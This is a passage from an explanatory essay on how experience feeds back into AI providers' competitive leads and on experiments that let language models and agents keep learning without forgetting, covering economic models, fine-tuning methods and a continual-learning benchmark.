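A follower can also learn from the leader. It can train on the leader's outputs, which is distillation, or hire the leader's staff. Suppose the follower obtains a quarter of the leader's experience in these ways. Its total is then $D_2 + D_1/4$, so the ratio between them is

$$\frac{D_1}{D_2 + D_1/4} < 4.$$

However strongly customers respond, the long-run experience ratio can't exceed 4, and with $b = 0.1$ the leader's error rate can be at most 13% lower than the follower's. But if $g$ is 12, a ratio close to 4 still gives the leader about five times as much work as the follower.

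Delays in copying raise the limit. If the leader's experience doubles before the follower obtains its quarter, the limit is 8. If each system obtains a fraction $s$ of the other's experience, the condition for a lead to grow at all tightens from $bg > 1$ to $bg > (1+s)/(1-s)$. With $s = 0.25$ and $b = 0.1$, $g$ would have to exceed about 17.

In *Competing with Big Data*, which models markets that run on user data, Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) point out that a firm can hire away a rival's best software developers, but the rival still has its user data. Hiring may therefore transfer the rival's methods without much of its experience with users. Distilling the rival's model transfers that experience more directly, because the model's outputs reflect what it learned from users, although they don't include the user records.

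Old experience also loses value, both through forgetting and because the world changes. If both systems lose the same fraction of their experience each year, the loss cancels out of the ratio, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{W_2}{D_2}\left(R^{bg} - R\right).$$

The condition for a growing lead is still $bg > 1$, but the lead changes at a different speed because $W_2/D_2$ is the ratio of new experience to the stock of old experience. When nothing is lost, the stock keeps growing and each month's work matters less. With $g = 5$ and steady work, a small lead then halves each time total experience quadruples. If both systems instead lose half their experience every year, it halves about every two years.

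Forgetting therefore helps a follower when feedback is weak, because the leader can't rely on what it learned long ago. When feedback is strong, forgetting hurts the follower, which wins too little new work to replace what it forgets. Its capability then declines, and it also falls further behind the leader.

### When a small difference decides everything

A $g$ above 10 looks extreme if customers gradually trade off quality against price and habit. It is more plausible if they consider a job worth handing over only when it will be done reliably.

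Suppose a job has twelve steps and any mistake spoils it. The follower makes a mistake on 1% of steps. The leader has ten times the experience, so it makes a mistake on 0.79% of them. The follower then completes 89% of these jobs correctly and the leader 91%. A customer who needs at least 90% of jobs done correctly gives every job to the leader, although few people would notice the difference between the two in an ordinary conversation.

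The follower would need nearly four times its present experience to reach 90%. If customers only have twelve-step jobs, it can't get that experience through ordinary work for them. It has to use practice tasks, copy the leader, or find customers who will accept more failures for a lower price. If it succeeds, both systems meet the threshold and the leader's advantage on these jobs mostly disappears. A threshold can therefore make a lead grow quickly for a while, but the lead will keep growing only if customers keep bringing harder jobs that only the leader can do.

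Customers also need different things, which spreads the work across more agents. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market in which agents built on language models compete for work. It measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and approaches 1 when a single agent gets everything. With 64 agents, raising the number of job types from 4 to 16 lowered the coefficient from 0.66 to 0.57, which is still very unequal.

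### A rival with less data can win

Economists have studied similar loops since before chatbots were widely used. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that compete on price over an unlimited number of periods. Each firm's product has a base value to customers, plus a value that rises with the firm's past sales until the firm has learned all it can. Customers all have the same preferences, so in each period one firm makes every sale.

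In this model, the firm that wins the first period wins all the others, because each sale improves its product. Which firm wins depends on how much value each firm's learning would create if that firm won every period from now on. A firm that starts with more data can still lose, because an entrant with more to gain can sell at a loss until it catches up.

In an invented example, an incumbent has finished learning, and its data adds 10 to the value of its product. An entrant's data adds nothing yet, but each period of sales would add 3, up to a total of 12. The products are otherwise equally good. If the firms discount each future period by 10%, the entrant's learning is worth an average of 9.3 per period, less than the incumbent's 10, and the incumbent wins. If more patient investors allow a discount of 5%, the average rises to 10.6 and the entrant wins.

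Hagiu and Wright distinguish between learning across users and learning within one user's history. In AI products, a shared update is learning across users, while a memory file or a private adapter is learning within one customer's history. For the same learning curve, the condition for winning is the same in both cases, but the winner earns more from learning across users. When a product learns both ways, customers also have to guess what others will choose. A developer will find it hard to switch once an assistant has learned from her project, so she wants to start with the one she expects other people's work to improve.

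Other assumptions fit less well. Many firms buy from several AI providers, but in the model all customers go to one. The basic model also leaves out copying. Hagiu and Wright do consider a rule that forces the incumbent to share its data, and find that it can leave customers worse off, because an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to offer low prices now. In *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the economics consultancy Oxera, they conclude that network effects from data are usually weaker and less likely to lock customers in than ordinary network effects, such as a telephone becoming more useful when more people have one.

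### Markets that tip

Prüfer and Schottmüller reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about competition. In their model, two firms take turns to invest in quality, users go where quality is higher, and revenue depends on the number of users, as it does for a search engine that sells advertising. A firm that raises its quality by $x$ pays

$$\frac{\gamma x^2}{2} + \alpha x (1 - D),$$

where $D$ here is the firm's share of users in the previous period, $\gamma$ sets the general difficulty of improving, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of user data. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, an improvement of 0.2 costs 0.04 for a firm with 80% of the users and 0.10 for a firm with 20%. The smaller firm has to pay two and a half times as much for the same step.

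The market eventually tips from almost any initial difference in quality, meaning that one firm takes all or nearly all of the demand and keeps it. Neither firm then has much reason to innovate, because the smaller one knows the leader could match any improvement more cheaply, and the leader knows the smaller one has given up.

This result holds only if quality has no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller explain that with a limit, the leader would run out of useful improvements and the other firm could catch up. For AI models, the limit probably depends on the task. An assistant that already names every database table correctly can't improve at that task, but performance in scientific research may be able to improve far beyond today's best.

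In the model, each firm also has exclusive use of its own data. If the firms share their data, both face the same costs, which removes the mechanism that makes the market tip. AI providers keep their usage records private, but distillation gives rivals some of the benefit. Much of an AI model's quality also comes from web text, practice tasks and compute, which a company can obtain without many users. The cost advantage of a large market share is therefore likely to be smaller for a general AI model than for a search engine.

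### A loop built for AI companies

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to AI providers. In the paper's economic model, providers combine compute with data, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other. An AI model's value depends on how it compares with its rivals, so a provider that doesn't improve loses money as others do. If providers gather useful data faster than their data loses value, competition becomes unstable even between evenly matched providers, and one of them takes the market.

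Much of this depends on an assumption about returns. Zhang and Zhang accept that extra data and compute reduce a model's prediction error by less and less, but they assume that the model's economic value rises more than proportionally. The two-system model similarly requires a value of $g$ large enough to turn a 21% difference in errors into a more than tenfold difference in work. Zhang and Zhang's computer simulation confirms their results, but they built it from the same mechanisms, so it can't show whether the assumption is true.

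The two models also differ on the loss of old data. In the two-system model, equal losses change only the speed, because customers compare only error rates. In Zhang and Zhang's model, fast enough decay can keep several providers in the market. Their model also allows for leaks through distillation and stolen weights, so a provider only partly controls what it has learned.

### Data about a moving target

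In *A Model of the Data Economy*, economists Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp (2026) treat data as an aid to prediction. In their model, many small firms try to predict something that keeps changing, such as what customers want. A firm that predicts better makes better goods, so it produces more, and its sales generate more data.

Data gathered from sales can produce increasing returns at first. A firm with little data makes poor goods, sells few of them and so gathers little data, which can leave it stuck. To get the data it needs, it may have to sell at a loss or give its product away for a while. Returns later diminish because prediction errors can't fall below zero and some events are unpredictable however much data a firm has. An earlier version of *Data and the Aggregate Economy* (Veldkamp, 2019) lists among its main results that inequality between firms rises and then falls as a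 consequence.

The model also gives a formula for how quickly knowledge goes out of date. Farboodi and Veldkamp measure a firm's knowledge, $\Omega$, by the precision of its forecast, which is one divided by the expected squared error. In each period, without new data, the firm loses the fraction

$$1 - \frac{1}{\rho^2 + \sigma^2 \Omega}.$$

Here $\rho$ is how strongly the target's position carries over to the next period, and $\sigma^2$ is the size of its random movements. With $\rho = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, a firm with $\Omega = 1$ loses 9% of its knowledge each period, and a firm with $\Omega = 10$ loses half. The second firm loses a larger share because it knew the target's position almost exactly, and that precision is of little use once the target moves.

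This gives followers an advantage that the two-system model leaves out by assuming both systems lose the same fraction. If the leader loses a larger fraction, its lead can shrink even when $bg$ is somewhat above 1. The effect should be strongest for knowledge that goes out of date quickly, such as prices, current software and a firm's procedures, and much weaker for durable skills such as arithmetic or finding the cause of a bug.

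In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, firms are too small to influence prices and can buy data from one another. These assumptions fit small software companies better than the few companies that train the largest models. The long-run limit also applies only if firms use data just for prediction. If they also use it for research and development, Farboodi and Veldkamp find that data can sustain growth. AI providers can use records of work both to predict what a user wants from the next reply and to develop a better model, and the usual diminishing returns may not apply to the second use.

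## Experiments on updating a model's weights without losing old skills

In the economic models, a provider gathers experience and slowly loses it. In a neural network, some of that loss can come from learning itself, because training on new material can erase old skills. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Controlled experiments have found that some training methods cause far less of it than others.

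### Why learning something new causes forgetting

Suppose a network has two inputs and two weights, and its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which it does with both weights at 1. It now has to learn to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Its current output for those inputs is 1, so training raises $w_1$ until it reaches 3. Training doesn't change $w_2$, because that weight has no effect on the output when the second input is 0. But when both inputs are 1, the network now outputs 4 instead of 2, so it can no longer do its old task.

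The network would get both tasks right with $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$. Training on the new example alone can't find this solution, because nothing in that example shows that $w_2$ should fall. Training on both examples together would find it.

The same thing happens with billions of weights. A training step moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ is the direction in which the error on the new task rises fastest. To a first approximation, the step changes the error on the old task by

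$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

Training on a new task raises the error on an old one when the product of the two tasks' gradients is negative, meaning that changes that help one task hurt the other. If the same changes help both, the product is positive and the old error falls. Ordinary fine-tuning never calculates the old task's gradient, so it doesn't correct for updates that raise the old error. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that this interference is unavoidable as long as a model uses the same weights for every task and doesn't train on all of its tasks at once.

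### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is dead units, which output zero for every training example. Units can die during training in the many networks whose units output zero whenever their total input is negative. A dead unit's gradient is also zero, so further training on those examples can't revive it, and the network has fewer working units for the next task.

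The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published in 2024. They trained image-recognition networks on a sequence of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a simple linear model. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because they tested each network only on the task it had just learned. Regularly resetting a few of the least useful units to random values largely prevented the decline. The experiment doesn't show how soon a large pretrained language model would have the same problem, and studies of language models have mostly measured forgetting.

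### Rehearsing old material

The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay. The developer keeps a sample of earlier training data and mixes it into each new batch, so that each update includes the old task's gradient. In the two-weight network, alternating between the old and new examples would bring $w_2$ down to −1.

Replay works, but Lin and colleagues argue that it scales badly, because the more a model has learned, the more old data it has to replay. Suppose a system gets 1,000 new examples a week and each week trains once on all the examples it has received so far. Over a year it would process about 1.4 million examples to learn from 52,000. Replaying only a sample takes less compute but leaves some skills unprotected. Modern language models also go through several stages of training, and Lin and colleagues point out that a developer has to preserve the results of each one.

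Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested re-invocation, which is closely related to replay but doesn't need the old training data. After fine-tuning, the model answers a set of general prompts, and further training moves its answers back towards the original model's.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, to call software tools correctly. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 42.9% to 63.2%, but its average on six older benchmarks fell from 65.5 to 56.0. Re-invocation brought that average back to 63.7 with almost no loss of accuracy on the new task. The recovery was less complete on a test of following instructions, where the score had dropped from 74.3 to 49.8 and re-invocation raised it only to 59.1.

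### Training on the model's own attempts

On-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just produced, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which usually trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. Most reinforcement learning of language models is on-policy.

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use a simple version, in which the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average:

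$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75, and training makes its tokens more likely. Each failed attempt gets −0.25, and its tokens become less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even if only one of them caused the failure. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

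Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on a model with three billion weights. They trained dozens of copies with different settings on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, then tested each copy on its new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO improved the new skill with hardly any change in the unrelated benchmark scores, while each gain from supervised fine-tuning came with substantial losses elsewhere, most of all in mathematics.

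The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had drifted from those of the original. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability after training. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. It is large if the trained model has nearly ruled out answers that the original often gave.

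They tested this predictor more thoroughly on a small image network that had to tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. Drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while the size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, drift explained 71%.

A made-up example shows why learning from a model's own attempts limits drift. A network sees a picture of a 4 and gives 90% of its probability to even digits, including 10% to "0". Reinforcement learning rewards every even answer, so it can scale those probabilities up until they total 100%. That is a drift of $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11, measured from the new model to the old one, as in the paper's proof. A supervised dataset that labels every even digit "0" requires a drift of $\ln(1/0.1)$, or about 2.3,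 for the same accuracy. In the proof's simplified setting, reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution closest to where it started.

Two further experiments support this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the set of labels that would cause the least possible drift, and supervised fine-tuning on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also tried a version of reinforcement learning that ignored failed attempts. This version forgot roughly as little as GRPO, whereas a method that used another model's failures forgot roughly as much as supervised fine-tuning. The protection therefore comes from training on the model's own answers, and learning from mistakes adds little. Shenfeld and colleagues still can't explain why drift on a new task disrupts unrelated skills.

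### Using a better-informed copy as the teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but a correction from a user usually comes as words or as an example of the right answer. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues designed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) to learn from examples while keeping the training on-policy. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher sees a question $x$ and an expert's answer $c$, and the student sees only the question. Training then works as follows:

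1. The student answers the question.
2. At each token of that answer, the teacher calculates which tokens it would have considered likely.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is the KL divergence between the two copies, measured on the student's own answers $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi(y|x,c)}\right].$$

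The method only works if the teacher can use the example without simply copying it. On the tool-use problems, the model's accuracy rose from 42% to 100% when it was given the expert's answer, but its drift from the original model was only 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a copy trained with supervised fine-tuning.

The table shows results for three skills, each learned by a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The first number in each cell is accuracy on the new skill, and the second is the average on the six older benchmarks.

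| Training | Tool use | Chemistry | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 / 65.5 | 32.1 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.2 / 56.0 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Supervised, then re-invocation | 63.1 / 63.7 | 66.0 / 60.2 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.6 / 65.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

When one model learned all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with SDFT, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost each skill as it moved on to the next. Some forgetting still occurred with SDFT. In the chemistry experiment, the average fell by only one point, but the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8. SDFT also takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and the student sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text..." when it hasn't been given any text.

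*iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT moves the student all the way to the teacher, which maximises plasticity. The paper's alternative sets how much of the teacher's information the student takes in, so a developer could accept less new learning to retain more old skills. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a mathematical analysis, also finds a tradeoff in self-distillation between accuracy on a single task and retention of earlier ones.

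Hübotter and colleagues apply the same idea to feedback from a computer. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model first attempts a problem. The teacher copy then receives the error message, along with a successful attempt from the same group if there is one, and re-evaluates the original attempt token by token. In one example, the model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is that the list shouldn't include $n$. The teacher's probabilities differ from the student's mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range, so training changes those tokens and leaves most of the answer alone. GRPO would penalise the whole answer.

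On 131 competitive programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. During training, each program had to pass a random half of the tests later used for scoring, so the result seems to measure progress on problems the model had practised rather than on new ones. On the biology and tool-use tests, GRPO sometimes did better.

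Hübotter and colleagues conclude that on-policy methods avoid catastrophic forgetting. The average score on four other tests fell only slightly, from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. The creative writing score, however, fell by about a fifth with SDPO, from 13.7 to 11.1. One such loss may not matter, but a system that updates every week could accumulate many.

### Changing only a few memory slots

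Another way to protect old skills is to leave most of the weights unchanged. LoRA adapters do this to some extent, but a small adapter still affects the model's output on every subject. Lin and colleagues instead use a model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots that replaces part of one ordinary layer. For each token, the model looks up only 32 slots in each of four parallel searches, so different subjects can use different slots.

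Updating every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar and other general work. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot $i$ with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}.$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the new material uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is how many of those batches use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that all of them use scores zero. For a slot that only ten use, the logarithm is about 4.5. Training changes the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

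In one experiment, researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and tested it on separate general-knowledge questions. Its score on the general questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but only 11% with sparse updates, which taught the new facts at least as well. The model was weak to begin with. It scored only 0.14 out of 1 on the general questions in the runs where ordinary fine-tuning taught it almost nothing, so even the 89% drop represents few lost correct answers.

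Few existing models have a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models after pretraining. It also reports little forgetting on questions of fact, while full fine-tuning severely damaged mathematical reasoning. Facts are a fairly easy case, because a system can often look them up. Lin and colleagues want agents that get better at programming as they work, but they haven't tested whether a skill like finding bugs also fits into a few hundred memory slots.

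### Parts that learn at different speeds

A system can also combine parts that change quickly with parts that change slowly. Self-distillation already does this in a simple way. If the teacher is always an exact copy of the current student, a random error in one update affects the teacher's next lesson, and training can spiral out of control. Both self-distillation studies therefore let the teacher follow slowly. After each step, its weights $\phi$ move a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the student's weights $\theta$:

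$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the teacher's weights reflect roughly the last hundred steps. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiment, the best accuracy was 36.1% when the teacher copied the student immediately, 48.8% when it never changed and 49.3% when it followed slowly. Nearly all of the benefit came from not copying the student immediately, since following it slowly added only 0.5 percentage points over keeping the teacher fixed.

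Nested Learning, an approach Google researchers presented in 2025, has different parts of a model update at different speeds. A standard language model adapts to its context with every token, but its weights stay fixed after training. Google's trial model, Hope, adds memory blocks between these two extremes, each with its own update rate. Blocks that update often can take in recent details, while those that update rarely can preserve older knowledge. Google reported that Hope predicted text better than standard models of similar size. A 2026 follow-up adds a "sleep" phase, in which the model stops taking in new material and consolidates recent lessons into parts that change more slowly. Even if the slow blocks forget little, the system still needs a way to choose which lessons to store in them.

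### Twenty facts in a row

Most of these experiments teach one skill or a few. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested a longer sequence of separate updates. They invented twenty facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen3-4B and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. Afterwards they tested the model on the first nineteen facts, using questions it had never seen. Some required reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

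When the training data repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model answered 1% of these questions correctly. When the data contained 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, the model answered 46% correctly. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

Training on varied examples protected facts the model had learned earlier, but not the fact the examples taught. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught one fact followed by ten others and changed the training data for each part. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first by about 38 percentage points. Using them for the first fact made no clear difference. This may be another effect of drift, because repeating one sentence changed the weights more than training for the same number of steps on varied examples.

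On-policy distillation scored 27% to 31%, against 46% for supervised fine-tuning on varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues gave their teacher only the fact, while SDFT's teacher had more information, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In SDFT's test of new knowledge, about natural disasters in 2025, the teacher was given both an article and a worked answer, and the student got 89% of questions fully right. When the teacher had only the article, this fell to 75%, below the 80% for supervised fine-tuning. The benefit of self-distillation therefore depends on giving the teacher good examples.

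O'Neill and colleagues looked at cases where the model had learned a fact from repeated statements and then failed every question about it. The sentence stating the fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. About 69% of the wrong answers also contained material from a fact learned later. The model may still have stored the old fact but been unable to retrieve it, although O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that anyone could recover it.

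Training on twenty facts with varied examples also lowered the model's score on a set of 100 general questions from 81% to 62%. A firm that wanted its coding assistant to remember the rule about singular table names would need varied examples of that rule and of every later correction, and might still end up with a worse assistant.

### From use to new weights and back

Those experiments start with prepared training data. Microsoft Research built a complete loop from use to new weights, which Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, tested on two small computer games. Each round of the loop has four steps:

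1. The model plays the game, and the system records its moves and the game's replies in text.
2. The model reads some of these records one at a time and writes down general lessons, such as a likely rule or a useful strategy, adding to its earlier notes.
3. A student copy trains on positions from other recorded games. It chooses its next move without the notes, and training moves its probabilities towards those of a frozen teacher copy that can see them.
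4. The updated student replaces the old model and plays more games, which provide the records for the next round.

The third step is self-distillation, with the notes in place of an expert's answer. The developer needs the records for this step, but not a reward or access to the game. This matters in deployment because a provider may receive a log of an agent's work but usually can't rerun the customer's systems.

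In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid without falling into either of two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes one box to a target on a six-by-six grid. The model had to work out the rules from feedback, such as being told that a move had hit a wall. Qwen3-1.7B initially won 7.3% of its Frozen Lake games. It won 23.8% with its own notes in the context and 31.1% after training put the lessons into its weights. For a Qwen3-4B model playing Sokoban, the figures were 7.5%, 18.2% and 21.4%. Further rounds brought more gains, and by the third round the 1.7B model's replies in Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter.

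Writing the lessons down first was essential. When the Sokoban teacher was given raw records instead of notes, training raised the win rate only to 7.8%. The small model also learned less from a larger model's notes than from its own, reaching 22.7% instead of 31.1%. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies may be too hard for the smaller one to carry out. If this result holds more widely, a weaker system may gain less than expected from copying a leading rival's notes.

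The loop largely preserved the model's ability to follow instructions, while training on the teacher's answers reduced it. However, the games are extremely simple. If the start and goal are always in opposite corners, as in the original rules of Frozen Lake, there are only 21 ways to place two holes. The 128 test maps must then include many repeats, and probably layouts the model saw in training. Even so, the small model won only 31.1% of its games after training.

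### Small models, short sequences and clean feedback

The language models in these experiments have between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial models. SDFT may work better in larger models. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a three-billion-weight model, but four points better with seven billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion. Larger models make better teachers because they make better use of examples. But as *RL's Razor* acknowledges, nobody has shown that the link between drift and forgetting holds in the largest models.

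The sequences are also short. An assistant that received ten corrections a day and trained on each separately would reach twenty updates on the second day. A provider can make fewer updates by collecting corrections and training on them together, which also makes replay easier, but users then wait longer for improvements.

User feedback is the hardest thing to reproduce. For the chemistry experiment, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used answers from a stronger model and kept only those that reached the correct result. Hübotter and colleagues used automatic tests, and Dong and colleagues used games that always gave accurate results. Users give incomplete corrections, contradict one another and accept work without checking it. The SDFT study leaves learning from noisy examples and user conversations to future work. In the Microsoft loop, nothing checks a lesson before training puts it into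 the weights. A false belief about a firm's accounts might go unnoticed for a year, whereas one about Frozen Lake soon makes the player fall into a hole.

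## Experiments on agents working through a stream of related tasks

A deployed agent usually does one job after another in the same codebase, database or office, and it has to work out what is worth keeping without a prepared training set. Several experiments from 2026 imitate this with a stream of related tasks, where each task first tests the agent and then gives it something to learn from. Some keep the model's weights fixed and let it learn only through context or notes. Others also update the weights, so the two approaches can be compared.

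### Separating learning from ability

An agent's score can rise during a stream without any learning, because the later tasks may simply be easier. A high score doesn't prove learning either, since a strong model can do well on every task while remembering nothing. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with both problems by running each system twice on the same tasks. In one run, the system keeps its experience from earlier tasks. In the other, it starts every task afresh. Their measure of learning, called normalized gain, is the difference between the two average rewards divided by the room for improvement:

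$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{experience}} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

Suppose an agent answers 40 questions, each worth at most 1, and averages 0.3 on the first 20 and 0.6 on the last 20. Without experience from earlier questions, it averages 0.3 and 0.5, so most of the improvement came from the later questions being easier. Over all 40 questions, it averages 0.45 with experience and 0.40 without, a gain of 0.05 out of a possible 0.60, or about 8%.

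### Six kinds of work

Continual Learning Bench covers six domains, each with patterns that an agent can discover and reuse. Two or three experts reviewed each test for realism.

| Work | Length of stream | What an agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 issues | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Answering questions from a database | 40 questions | How the tables store their data |
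| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 scans | Which channels exist but are silent |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 datasets | How patients' traits affect survival |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | Growth rates by product and city |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed habits |

The regularities are meant to be ones that a model can't have learned in training. The bug-fixing test may be an exception, because it uses real public projects that could have been in the models' training data.

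In the database test, the agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer scores 1 point, minus a fifteenth of a point for each exploratory query, and a wrong answer scores 0. The tables have obscure names, such as "g2_reviews" for reviews of electronics. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers details like these can answer later questions with very few queries.

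After question 20, the database goes through a migration like those companies carry out when they change software. A new column holds the updated electronics prices, but the old column remains. A query that uses the old column still runs and returns a plausible but outdated price, so an agent that relies on its memory gets no error message.

### Plain context against memory systems

The simplest way to keep experience is to leave the full record of earlier tasks in the model's context. Asawa and colleagues tested twelve systems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with this full record had the highest gain, at 25.4%. Claude Code, which used the same model but summarised the record when it grew too long, gained 23.9%.

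Dedicated memory systems select or condense the record instead. With a notepad, the model updates its own notes at every step. ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) keeps a playbook of lessons and revises it after each task. Mem0 extracts memories at each step and later gives the model the ten that seem most relevant. The table compares these systems and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, all running GPT-5.4.

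| System with GPT-5.4 | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Plain context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory. Plain context did outperform ACE and the notepad here, but Mem0 matched it at the same cost. The margins of error are also wide, at about nine percentage points either way for plain context with GPT-5.4.

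In the radio test, a transmitter may fall silent for many scans, so an agent has to keep listing channels it can no longer detect. GPT-5.4 raised its total reward from 19.8 to 46.2 with plain context, but its reward stayed at 19.8 with ACE. ACE's playbook had therefore preserved almost nothing useful about the silent channels.

Notes can also hurt performance. Over 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a standard betting unit) when it played each hand afresh, 340 with plain context, and only 115 with its notepad. But the same notepad was the best system at sales forecasting.

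Averages over the six domains hide much of this variation. Applying the gain formula to each domain shows that Sonnet 4.6 with plain context captured about 71% of the possible improvement in sales forecasting but only 3% in poker. Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of its overall gain. Agents in that test could also save files from one year to the next, and the company discarded its old sales data, so part of what counts as learning was keeping that data.

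A system that starts badly can also show a large gain and still perform poorly. In the disease test, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system and the lowest reward. Even with its experience, it did worse than if it had given every group of patients the same average survival rate.

### Holding on too long and changing too fast

Agents commonly failed by forming a mistaken belief early on and keeping it, even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. Some agents instead overreacted to their latest result. In one sales run, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year for the next five years. A year later it decided it had underestimated demand, and forecast growth from 321 to 580. Its overall score had moved only from 0.945 to 0.936.

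Asawa and colleagues measure this balance between stability and plasticity by splitting each system's gain into two parts. The gain on the first task after a change, such as a new opponent in poker, measures how well earlier lessons carry over, and the gain on the tasks that follow measures how quickly the agent adapts. GPT-5.4 had almost no gain on the first task with either plain context or ACE, so it had to relearn nearly everything after each change. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most but adapted less well.

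Some agents also had the right information and didn't use it. In the disease test, one agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but its dataset lacked the traits that defined 28 of them. Earlier datasets had included those traits. The agent decided that the 28 groups belonged to a different study and gave them all the same three figures. A bigger or more accurate memory wouldn't have fixed this, because the agent didn't recognise that the earlier data was relevant.

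### Combining past attempts with new weights

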